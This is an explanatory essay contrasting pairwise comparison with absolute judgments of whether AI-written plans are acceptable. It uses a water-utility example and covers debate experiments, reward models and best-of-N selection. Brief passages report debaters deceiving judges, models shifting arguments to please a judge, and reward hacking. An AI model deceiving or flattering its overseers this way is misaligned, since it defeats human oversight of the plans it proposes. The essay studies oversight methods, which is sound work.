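# Pairwise comparison of AI plans versus absolute judgments of plan acceptability

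## What is the difference between comparing plans and accepting one?

An AI system can write a plan for a task such as building a factory or replacing the software that runs a pumping station. When several systems submit plans for the same task, the person deciding can make a pairwise comparison, judging which of two plans is better. They can also make an absolute judgment about whether a single plan is good enough to approve and carry out. In daily life, the two methods tend to lead to the same choice because the best available option is usually tolerable. But if every available plan is bad, a comparison still identifies a better one, even though none is good enough to carry out.

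### The open agency model

The setting in which several AI systems propose plans and someone else decides comes from the "open agency model", which Eric Drexler set out at the University of Oxford. He was arguing against an older picture of advanced AI, in which one powerful agent has its own goals, forms plans internally (perhaps in a form nobody can read) and acts on them. Drexler instead divides the work, much as a large organisation does. People state a goal as a prompt. Generative models, such as today's language models, write a range of proposals, most of which are discarded, and critics help with the selection. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, on a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler has in mind jobs such as developing a drug or deploying a communication system. He thinks a single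 agent is fine for driving a car or playing a board game.

These are roles, and Drexler is explicit that they need not belong to different machines: one very capable model could fill several of them. Three of the roles matter for choosing a plan. A proposer is an AI system that submits a plan and earns a reward if that plan is chosen. A critic points out flaws in plans; it may be a rival proposer, or it may have no plan of its own. The judge decides between the plans, or decides whether a plan may go ahead, and can be a person or a model. Drexler wants a person. His follow-up article, *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, has the line "choice is a human function", with AI systems there to evaluate and explain. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a post of January 2025, he adds that the advising systems should compete with one another to identify problems. (Two of them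 might argue against each other in front of the judge, which is the idea behind debate.)

How the judge is supposed to select a plan is much less clear. The original text assigns the job to "comparison and evaluation mechanisms" without specifying how the two kinds of judgment combine. It leaves open whether comparison comes first, whether a plan can win the comparison and still fail the evaluation, and what happens if every plan fails. A footnote suggests absolute judgment when it describes poorly explained plans as "good candidates for rejection", since rejecting a plan for a poor explanation is a judgment on that plan alone. A later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, suggests comparison. It has decision-makers "compare and choose", and mentions that proposals can be discarded, but gives no standard for discarding them. This is a gap more than a mistake, since Drexler was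 describing a division of labour, not a decision rule, but anyone who builds such a system has to supply a rule.

One project that borrowed the name, the Open Agency Architecture, did commit to judging plans by acceptance. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* explains that in this proposal, by a researcher who goes by Davidad, the system's strategy must come with a proof that it satisfies requirements people have set beforehand. This is about the strictest form of acceptance, since the strategy passes only if the proof holds, whatever other strategies were available. Few plans for factories or pumping stations will come with a proof, so for most purposes the judge has to work with estimates.

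### Three plans for a water utility

Suppose a water utility has to replace the software that controls its pumps and valves, and it asks three AI systems for plans. Before any plan arrives, the utility sets an acceptability threshold, the standard that a plan must meet to be carried out, whatever the alternatives are. Its threshold is at most a 1% chance of a serious outage. Plan A has a 4% chance, plan B 6% and plan C 9%.

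The numbers are invented. To rule out mistakes by the judge, the example assumes that the judge knows them exactly, which no real judge would. It also covers only the plans' risk, not their cost or speed.

On risk alone, plan A beats plans B and C, and B beats C. All three still fail the threshold, and A's risk is four times the threshold. Both results are correct, because the comparisons rank the plans against each other, while the absolute judgments measure each plan against a standard set before the plans existed.

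Changing which plans are compared can change the winner without making any plan more acceptable. If the proposer of A withdraws its plan, B wins even though B hasn't changed. If someone adds a fourth plan with a 15% chance of an outage, C wins a comparison for the first time. Neither change brings any plan's risk closer to the 1% threshold. Changing the threshold, however, can make plans acceptable without changing their ranking. If the software would only run a training rig, where a failed pump does no harm, and the utility would tolerate a 10% chance of failure, all three original plans would pass, in the same order as before.

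The threshold for accepting a plan depends on the task and on who bears the risk. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) model how people judge text from a language model, with a stricter threshold for questions that need factual precision than for creative requests, where readers forgive small errors. They tested their method on short texts, not plans, but the threshold should depend on context at least as strongly for plans. For example, a utility that serves hospitals has reason to set a stricter threshold than one that waters golf courses.

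### Why neither judgment yields the other

If all three risks were divided by ten, plan A would carry a 0.4% chance of an outage, B 0.6% and C 0.9%. Every comparison would come out the same, but every plan would now be acceptable. A judge who has only the results (A beats B, A beats C, B beats C) therefore cannot tell whether the utility should install any of these plans. Having a thousand more reviewers repeat the comparisons would make the order more certain but would not show whether any plan is acceptable.

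The same gap appears when developers train language models. They show people two responses to a prompt, record which one they prefer, and use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores each response. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, this training does not establish whether a response is "absolutely good", only which of two responses to the same prompt should score higher. Rho and Lee give the mathematical reason. In the standard model, the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A score of 3 might therefore belong to an excellent response or to the best of a terrible batch. Rho and Lee also object, fairly, that people in the field often treat the preferred response as a desirable one anyway.

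Judgments of acceptability don't always determine a ranking either. If the judge reports only that plans A, B and C are all unacceptable, or all acceptable, nobody can recover their order from that. When the verdicts differ, a plan that passes must rank above one that fails, at least if the judge is consistent and uses the same criteria to compare plans as to accept them.

*Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference* (Brams and Sanver, 2006) treats rankings of candidates and approval of candidates as different kinds of information and notes that "one cannot be derived from the other". It writes a voter's ranking from left to right, with a bar separating the approved candidates on the left from the rest. A voter who approves of two candidates out of four has the ballot *a b | c d*. The utility's judge, who rejects all three plans, has the ballot *| A B C*. Three plans can be ranked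 in six orders, and the bar can go in four places, so there are 24 possible ballots. A full set of comparisons determines the order but leaves four possible places for the bar, while three rejections determine the bar's place but leave all six orders possible.

With several judges, comparisons and judgments of acceptability can favour different plans. Brams and Sanver give an example with three voters, whose ballots are *a b | c*, *b | a c* and *c | a b*. Each ballot ranks the candidates from left to right, and the voter approves only of those before the bar. Candidate *a* beats both *b* and *c* by two votes to one, but only one voter approves of *a*, while two approve of *b*. If the voters were a panel of engineers and the candidates were plans, the panel would prefer *a* to each alternative even though most of its members would refuse to carry it out.

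An absolute judgment can be a score instead of a yes or no, and scores can be sorted. The utility's percentages are an example, since anyone who knows that A carries a 4% risk and B carries a 6% risk also knows which is safer. But sorting works only if the scores are fine enough to separate the plans, and judges often give coarse ones. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model scored responses one at a time, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt received identical scores. Those were responses to prompts, not plans, but a judge who marks plans out of ten could easily give A, B and C a 3 each, which would leave them unranked. Somebody also still has to decide which score is a pass.

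### What the judge is allowed to do

What the judge thinks of the plans is separate from what the judge is allowed to do about them. A forced choice requires the judge to choose one of the plans offered, while an accept-none option also lets the judge turn them all down. Under a forced choice, the utility's judge correctly names A, the least bad of the three, and the utility installs software with a 4% chance of a serious outage. With an accept-none option, the judge can send all three plans back.

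A pairwise comparison easily becomes a forced choice without anyone deciding that it should. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a study of language models as judges, defines the comparison as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns the label of one response, so the judge cannot answer "neither". *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* examined 3,662 pairs that the scores had left tied, although the study's reference standard preferred one response in each pair. When asked to compare the responses directly, the model named a winner 97.9% of the time. This is useful for finding the better response, but it is not evidence that the better response is good.

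A procedure can collect absolute judgments and still force a choice. In one of the voting systems that Brams and Sanver propose, every voter marks which candidates are acceptable. If no candidate gets approval from a majority, the one with the most approvals still wins. Voters may approve of nobody, but Brams and Sanver note that this is a dominated strategy, meaning that some other ballot never serves the voter worse and sometimes serves the voter better. Forcing a choice makes sense in an election, where someone has to take the seat, but a utility can usually keep its old software running while it asks for better plans.

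If the old software is close to failing, refusing A, B and C may be more dangerous than installing A, and the utility may have good reason to set a looser threshold than 1%. The case for a looser threshold depends on the condition of the old software, not on A being safer than B.

### When the difference does not matter

A comparison is often enough. Suppose a fourth system offers the utility plan D, with a 0.5% chance of an outage. D is less risky than A, B and C, and it is also under the 1% threshold. If at least one plan is acceptable and the comparison finds it, a judge who only compares plans will install the same software as one who also checks the threshold. If two plans are acceptable, the judge could even confuse them and still choose one with a risk under 1%.

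Comparison may fail to find the acceptable plan unless the judge compares the plans on the same thing that the threshold measures. If D costs three times as much as A, a judge who asks which plan is better overall might well choose A, even though D is acceptable and A is not. A judge who only makes comparisons also cannot tell whether the options include an acceptable plan like D.

The difference also matters less when a poor choice is easy to reverse. Drexler mentions travel planning as an everyday case of his model, and if the bookings can be cancelled for free, it hardly matters whether the chosen itinerary met some standard. For larger tasks, his *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* similarly recommends limiting the stakes of any single proposal and having agents carry out plans step by step, so that people can review and revise them along the way. The utility could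 install plan A at one small pumping station first, with the old controller ready to take over. If the new software fails there, a few streets lose pressure for an hour and the utility goes back to the proposers.

This works for faults that appear early and at small scale. A fault that appears only once every station runs the new software would get through the trial and cause the serious outage that the threshold was supposed to prevent. Someone also has to decide that the first station is safe enough for a trial. That is also an absolute judgment, but it is probably much easier to get right because it concerns one pumping station instead of the whole network.

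## How does debating a plan differ from debating a question with a fixed answer?

The water utility's judge knew exactly how risky plans A, B and C were. A real judge would have to find out, and the plans might be too long or too technical for anyone at the utility to check. One proposed remedy is a two-sided debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge names the winner. Researchers have tried it mostly on questions with a correct answer, such as why a family in a story is travelling. If one of the two answers is correct, a judge who picks the better one has picked the correct answer, but the better of two plans may still be bad.

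### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. It has five steps:

1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. Alice and Bob take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.
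5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one system gains the other loses, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge might have instructions to reward whichever system "said the most useful true thing". After training, the systems can answer without debating, since they should have learned to give answers that would hold up in a debate.

All of this depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game. If that holds, a liar loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, and both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that might be true in some settings and false in others.

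One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. The judge can't count them all, but can ask Alice how many lie in each half of the range. If she correctly says 95 for the lower half, she has to say 75 for the upper half, where there are only 73. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice splits it again. Because her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong at every split, and Bob can point to that half. After about ten splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

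For a debate with one statement each, the general rule is a short formula:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Alice makes a statement about a question, Bob replies, and a judge accepts or rejects Alice's statement. Alice wins if she can make a statement that the judge would accept whatever Bob replied. The judge only has to hear the reply that Bob thinks is strongest, because if a capable opponent's best attack fails, the weaker ones would probably have failed too.

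Irving and colleagues prove that, with enough turns, a judge who can check only small steps could settle any problem in PSPACE, a huge class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge never makes a mistake. It also concerns statements that are either true or false, which plans are not.

### Alaska or Bali

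The same paper has an example that looks much more like a plan, in which someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has in effect admitted that Bali beats Alaska.

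Picking a vacation is a choice of action, and no fact makes Bali the correct answer in the way that 168 is the correct number of primes below 1,000. The game treats the choice as a contest between alternatives, so Bob attacks Alaska by naming somewhere better, without having to argue that Alaska would be a bad vacation. The paper presents the game as covering actions generally. It describes debating a "question or proposed action" and suggests one debate per action for a robot that has to act step by step.

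In the formula, x is now Alice's destination and y is Bob's rival destination, and the judge accepts x if it is at least as good as y. The formula then means that there is a destination no other destination beats. Alice can win only by opening with such a destination, so two statements are enough to find the best vacation. Irving and colleagues add the condition that the judge can rank pairs of destinations.

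The judge has to be able to rank every pair that Bob might bring up. Suppose Alaska is the best destination and Bali the second best, and the judge gets only that comparison wrong. Bali then beats every other destination, so two skilled debaters will settle on it instead of Alaska. Longer debates are supposed to correct such mistakes, as the exchange about the passport does. They can't help if the judge's preferences are circular, because every destination then loses to some other one.

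In the water utility example, the ideal version of this game is stronger than a comparison of three plans because Bob isn't confined to A, B and C. If he can think of plan D, he will use it to beat A, and the utility will end up with an acceptable plan. But if nobody can devise a plan that meets the threshold, Bob has no reply that beats plan A, and it wins even though it is unacceptable.

### What changes when the subject is a plan

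A plan has no answer key, so it's hard to tell afterwards whether the judge chose well. If the utility installs plan A and a year passes without an outage, it has learned very little, because that would happen 96% of the time with a 4% risk and 99% of the time with a 1% risk. It will also never learn what would have happened under plan B.

The lack of an answer key is also a problem during the debate, since an argument has to end in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. The judge can inspect some parts of a plan, such as the contract with the supplier or the results of a software test, but can't check whether the pumps will fail next winter.

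Chance makes this worse. The method of splitting a claim in half also works for simulations, where Alice says how a process ends and Bob narrows the dispute to a single step, but only if each step has one definite result. If every step involves chance, Alice can choose outcomes that are each plausible but extremely unlikely to all happen together. Someone defending plan A could describe a year in which every pump restarts at the first attempt. If each of a thousand restarts has a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only about 37%. Bob could reply with an equally plausible year that ends in an outage. That may be a fair way to argue that stories cannot settle the matter, but a dishonest Bob could also use it against an honest description. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

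The judge of a plan also has to weigh risk against cost and speed. The count of primes is a sum, so a mistake in the total must show up in one of its parts. For plans, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater should summarise all the evidence and the other should challenge any part of the summary. They think this works when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they aren't sure it works otherwise. I expect trouble whenever the dispute is about the weights, because Alice and Bob can agree that plan B is cheaper and plan A is safer, which leaves neither of them a false statement to expose.

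The right answer also depends on whose plan it is. Some of the short-story questions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) were ambiguous, but judges could guess which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Outside an experiment there is no such writer, and the answer depends on the judge's own situation, values and goals, which the debaters have to know or ask about. A debater might also persuade the judge to frame the question in a way that goes against the judge's interests.

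Julian Michael, that work's first author, went further a year later in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024). He rejected the argument that a method for getting true answers would be enough to make AI systems do what people want. He described a "specification gap" between what people say they want and what they do want. For example, the utility might specify its 1% limit on outages but forget water quality. A perfectly honest debate could then establish that plan D meets the limit, even though the plan would give residents brown water.

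Michael also describes an "idealization gap" between what people think they want and what they would want after careful thought, which he says nobody knows how to bridge. Because different people value different things, he doubts that one debater could serve everyone. He proposes experiments in which an AI system helps someone work out and state what they want, and the person later judges whether the new statement is better than the old one. He concedes that a person could be manipulated into saying yes.

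Finally, both sides may be defending something bad. In the same talk, Michael says that how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that improves the model is "a little bit underexplored", though he expects the problem to be solvable. He is talking about training, where rewarding the less bad answer may be quite sensible. If judges keep preferring a 4% risk to a 6% risk, the proposers may learn to write safer plans. But a utility about to install one of the plans gets no such benefit from choosing A.

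### Experiments with one correct answer

The 2018 game lets both systems choose their answers, so the rules don't guarantee that either answer is right. The experiments added that guarantee. In Irving and colleagues' own small test, one program always argued for the digit shown in a picture and the other always lied. Between them, they revealed six pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, and the honest program won 88.9% of the debates.

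Michael and colleagues studied natural-language debates between people, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations verified by software. The researchers assigned one debater the correct answer to a question about the story and the other a tempting wong answer, so one side was always right. For comparison, they used consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is correct half the time while the judge asks questions.

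*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the stories and the pairing of a correct answer with a tempting wrong one, but used language models as debaters. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a small model to win debates. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although nobody had told the model which answers were correct. Training consultants to persuade brought no such gain.

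Guessing would give 50% in every row of this table:

| Study | Debaters | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
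| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained Llama 3 model | Retrained GPT-4 Turbo | 77% | 68% | – |

These results are good for debate, except in the second row, where the difference is too small to mean anything. In all five rows, though, the judges lacked a text that the debaters had. A judge at the utility can usually read the whole plan but lacks the skill to see what is wrong with it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science and logic, and generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong one. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when no text was hidden from the judge, a condition that more closely resembles judging a plan, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering the question alone. The models were those of 2024 and had no training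 in debate, so today's systems might do better.

In a further test, Arnesen and colleagues gave the judge speeches for both answers, written by models that never saw each other's arguments. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for real debate. Most of the benefit apparently came from seeing the evidence for both answers side by side, and the researchers found little sign that refutation affected the verdict. Seeing both sides helps when exactly one answer is correct, because strong evidence for one is then evidence against the other. That inference fails for plans because both could be unsafe, so proof that plan B would flood a pumping station gives no reason to think that plan A is safe.

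When a question has only two possible answers, one debater always defends the right one, even if the other chooses its own side and picks wrongly. Kenton and colleagues tried an "open" debate in which one model argues for the answer it believes and its opponent has to argue for the other. When the first model chose wrongly, judges noticed far more often than they did in consultancy. Debates about plans lack this guarantee, because when one model proposes a dangerous plan, its rival's plan may be dangerous too.

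The classic experiments measure whether a judge can find the correct answer when it is one of two, not whether a judge would notice that neither option is good. Khan and colleagues also limit their results to debates with verified evidence, since without it a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Most claims about what a plan will do can't be verified this way, because there is no text to quote from.

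### Experiments without an answer key

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing debate about plans by using questions with no correct answer. Two thirds of their original 300 questions came from a collection of moral scenarios in which someone must choose between two actions. They kept the 145 on which each model's opinion stayed the same when they reworded the question. Four language models debated, and a weaker model judged.

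Because the questions had no answer key, the researchers could not calculate the judge's accuracy and could only study which side won and why. About 85% of the time, the judge chose the same side of a question regardless of which model argued for it. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs had a large influence on its verdicts. When the models took turns, the judge also tended to favour the one that argued second. When the researchers described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a model's own, the model often switched to the side that judge would prefer.

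The models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions, which supports the 2018 claim about lying, at least if lying means arguing for something one doesn't believe. However, a different model that compared single arguments rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. These findings should concern a utility, because a debate that mostly returns the judge's existing opinion adds little to asking the judge directly. But the judge in this study was a language model, and people may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for judges' prior beliefs and reports the difference described in its title, though its debates are also about which side has the correct answer.

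Other work from 2026 aims at open-ended tasks but mostly does not test debate on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) lists "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic check, as a direction for future research. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions but still defines debate as an argument about whether an output is correct. None of these experiments asked a judge to choose between two plans that both deserved refusal.

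### Debating whether a plan is acceptable

A supporter of debate can answer much of this by changing the question. Instead of asking whether A is better than B, the utility can ask whether plan A has at most a 1% chance of causing a serious outage. If Alice says yes and Bob says no, one of them must be right, so the guarantee from the experiments holds again. The utility can hold the same debate about plans B and C. "No" is the correct answer for all three plans, and Bob can win without defending a bad plan of his own. The 2018 rules need no change, since one of the paper's sample questions, "Should we interview Eve?", already asks for a decision about one candidate.

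The formula also fits if x is a plan together with the case for it and y is an objection instead of a rival plan. It then means that there is a plan the judge still accepts after every possible objection, which is much closer to what the utility wants to know.

This version has some experimental support. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a task and one proposed answer, and a critic helps the judge decide whether the answer is correct. Debate helped with this absolute judgment. The tasks involved computer code and abstract puzzles, where the experimenters could verify the answers.

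For plans, the reply works only as well as the threshold it relies on. If the utility asks whether plan A is "acceptable" without giving a number, Alice and Bob can agree on a 4% risk and still disagree about the answer. Evidence can't settle that disagreement, because the utility has to decide how much risk to take. A written number settles it but brings back Michael's specification gap, since the number may leave out something the residents care about.

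Even with a good threshold, the risk may be hard to estimate. Suppose plan A has ten independent faults, each with a 0.4% chance of causing an outage. Each looks tolerable, but together they create a risk of about 4%. Bob can't win by pointing to one of them. He has to make Alice list her risks and add them up, then challenge a figure or name a risk she left out. This resembles the debate about primes until the last step, where the judge has to decide whether a particular valve sticks once in a thousand attempts. An old valve may have maintenance records, but for new software there may be nothing to look up, and the list will omit any fault that neither debater has thought of.

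In the experiments, each side was also equally likely to be right, which might not be true of real proposals. Suppose only 10 of every 100 plans are acceptable, and the judge is right 84% of the time about good and bad plans alike. (The 84% comes from the human debates about stories and may not carry over to plans.) The judge would pass about 8 of the 10 acceptable plans and about 14 of the 90 unacceptable ones, so well over half of the plans that passed would be unacceptable. A judge who knew how rare good plans were could demand stronger evidence, but would then reject more of the good ones.

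Debating whether a plan is acceptable also requires someone to argue that it isn't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in ordinary use, a person often decides whether to accept a single model's answer without hearing from an opponent, which makes the exchange a consultancy. A utility that asks the proposer of plan A whether the plan is safe is in this position. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The utility can improve its odds of judging the plan correctly by having a second system attack it, provided that system gains something by finding real faults.

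## Why can a comparison select the least bad of several unsafe plans?

The utility's judge could rank plans A, B and C correctly and still not know that all three were too risky. The reason is easy to see in the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise results into one score per plan. Developers also use the model to train reward models and rank language models, so the problem is not limited to water utilities.

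### How comparisons become scores

Two judges may disagree about which of two plans is better, and the same judge may choose differently on another day. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts how often one plan wins against another.

Give each plan a positive number for its strength, and suppose that two plans win against each other in proportion to their strengths:

P(i beats j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

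A plan with strength 3 then beats a plan with strength 1 three times in four. It is easier to work with scores that can be any number, positive or negative, so statisticians write each strength as exp(s), where s is the plan's score:

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s_i) gives the usual form:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

If plans i and j have equal scores, each wins half the time. As i's score rises further above j's, i's chance of winning approaches 1.

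The same formula follows from an assumption about how judges make mistakes. In Rho and Lee's model, a judge perceives each option's true score plus a random error and picks the option whose score looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, and the judge has two options and cannot reject both, the formula above gives each option's exact chance of winning.

Anyone who knows how often a plan wins can also work backwards to the scores. If plan i wins with probability p, its odds of winning are p/(1 − p), and the score gap is the natural logarithm of those odds:

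s_i − s_j = ln(p / (1 − p))

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this equation to estimate how much better one language model's output is than another's. Suppose a panel of engineers prefers plan A to plan B three times in four. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. If B also beats C three times in four, A leads C by about 2.20, and the model predicts that A will beat C nine times in ten. (A panel that preferred C to A would have a preference cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce.)

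The gap depends on how reliably the panel prefers A, which is not the same as how much safer A is. If a careful panel prefers a 0.4% risk to a 0.6% risk nine times in ten, the gap is 2.20. The gap is only 0.41 if a careless panel prefers a 4% risk to a 9% risk six times in ten, even though the difference in risk is much larger. The judge in the original example knew every risk exactly, so A would beat B every time and the estimated gap would be infinite.

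### The missing zero

The formula shows why shifting every score by the same amount changes no prediction. Suppose the panel's results give plan A a score of 1.10 and plan B a score of 0. Now subtract 10 from both. A has −8.90 and B has −10, which looks much worse, but the gap is still 1.10 and A still wins three times in four. In the formula, the tens cancel:

(s_j − 10) − (s_i − 10) = s_j − s_i

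The panel knows how much better one plan is than another but not whether either is acceptable, so the plan it selects could still be unsafe.

More comparisons can't determine the score at which a plan becomes acceptable. Xu and colleagues fit the model by finding the scores that make the observed wins most probable, and that calculation uses only the differences between pairs of scores. Software still has to set a zero point, and a common convention is to make the average score zero. Plans A, B and C would then score 1.10, 0 and −1.10, and A's positive score would mean only that it was better than the average of three unacceptable plans.

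Xu and colleagues also convert their scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The panel's gap of ln 3 is about 191 points on this scale. Elo ratings have no meaningful zero either, so a rating such as 1,400 shows only how a plan compares with others on the same list, not how good it is in absolute terms.

A reference plan could fill the gap. AlpacaEval, the test of language models that Xu and colleagues studied, compares every model's responses with those of one fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The utility could likewise compare each proposal with an older plan that its engineers had examined and found just good enough. A plan that usually beat the reference would then probably be acceptable, at least if the panel compared the two on outage risk. But the engineers' verdict on the older plan was an absolute judgment, so the utility would still be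 relying on one. (An option to reject every plan can also supply a zero, for much the same reason.)

### What reward models learn from comparisons

Developers usually fit this formula when they train a reward model, using a neural network to calculate the scores. They collect choices instead of ratings because choosing between responses can be easier than scoring them. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a rater who can't tell whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) likewise attributes the popularity of comparisons to the difficulty of getting well-calibrated scores from people and AI judges.

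Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the missing constant can be different for every prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 2 to the best plan for a pumping station and 5 to the best plan for a factory. These scores don't show that the factory plan is better, or that either plan is fit to carry out. Because the network uses the same weights for every prompt, it may well give terrible work a low score on any prompt, but this training objective doesn't require it to.

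The lack of a fixed zero does little harm when training a language model, because adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which responses the model should produce more often. It becomes a problem when someone uses the same score to decide whether a plan is acceptable, for example by letting an agent carry out any plan that scores above 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a reward model on new comparisons, on its calibration and on the behaviour that results from using it, rather than relying on raw scores. New comparisons alone would not be enough, since a reward model could put A, B and C in the right order every time without showing whether any of them is acceptable.

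Choosing the training pairs more carefully helps in other ways. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* studies a method in which a judge picks the best of N responses and a developer pairs it with either the worst response or a random other one. The paper argues that the comparisons matter as well as the quality of the winners, so the common assumption that larger batches produce better training data because they produce better winners is incomplete.

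*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if the losing responses in the comparisons are all obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals and miss subtle problems with truthfulness. A reward model trained on plans could similarly learn to penalize a proposal that would flood the control room on its first day, but not one with a 4% chance of failure.

### When every plan fails

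A comparison can select the least bad of several unsafe plans only when no plan is acceptable or when the judge misses one that is. To see how often the first case might happen, suppose each proposer has a 30% chance of writing an acceptable plan and the judge always finds an acceptable plan if there is one.

If four proposers each fail 70% of the time, independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A judge who compares their plans, without deciding whether any is acceptable, therefore selects an acceptable plan about 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a single proposer.

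But if all four proposers make the same errors, their plans are either all acceptable or all unacceptable. The chance that every plan is unacceptable is then 0.7, the same as with one proposer.

Real proposers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of all tasks contain a trap that makes every proposer fail, and each proposer independently has a 60% chance of success on the other half. Each still succeeds 30% of the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁴, or about 0.51.

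| Number of proposers | All fail, independent errors | All fail, half of tasks contain a trap | All fail, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 58% | 70% |
| 4 | 24% | 51% | 70% |
| 10 | 3% | 50% | 70% |

Adding proposers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If half of the tasks contain a trap, a hundred proposers would do hardly any better than four.

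A shared flaw is a defect present in every plan on offer, so comparing the plans doesn't reveal it. Suppose a utility sends all its proposers a map of the pipes that leaves out an old valve, and every plan goes wrong at that valve. If this lowers each plan's true score by 10, the differences between the scores stay the same, and so do the results of the comparisons.

Proposers may share flaws because they have the same wrong information or because their developers trained them on much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that a plan is safe. The utility in this example would gain more from a new survey of its pipes than from six more proposers with the old map.

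More proposals also give a judge more chances to make a mistake, even if the judge checks for acceptability. Rho and Lee tested this with short texts. A small language model continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment detection program stood in for a human judge, counting positive continuations as acceptable and negative ones as unacceptable. They trained a reward model on which a score of zero marked the limit of acceptability, and used it to pick the highest-scoring of N continuations. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the chosen texts improved, but the number of unacceptable texts that the reward model wrongly scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210.

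Choosing the highest-scoring plan tends to select one whose score is too high. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable plans. If it reviews 32 unacceptable plans and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Rho and Lee argue that false acceptances increase with the number of candidates on "hard" prompts, where the generator is very unlikely to produce anything acceptable. When acceptable responses are common, a larger batch usually contains an acceptable one to select.

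Rho and Lee's numbers should be treated with some caution. They say that they used 1,000 prompts and that 88% of approvals at N = 32 were correct. If the other 12% amounted to 210 texts, there were about 1,750 approvals, which is more than the number of prompts. The rise in wrong approvals also doesn't show that approvals became less trustworthy, because correct approvals may have risen as well.

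### Eyewitnesses and the missing culprit

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in police lineups. A lineup contains one suspect and several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent too, the witness should choose nobody.

Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University, argued that witnesses tend to choose whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit. Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, call this a relative judgment. Its weakness is that someone always looks more like the culprit than the others do, even when the culprit is absent. A witness making an absolute judgment would instead compare each person in the lineup with their memory of the culprit and choose someone only if the match was good enough.

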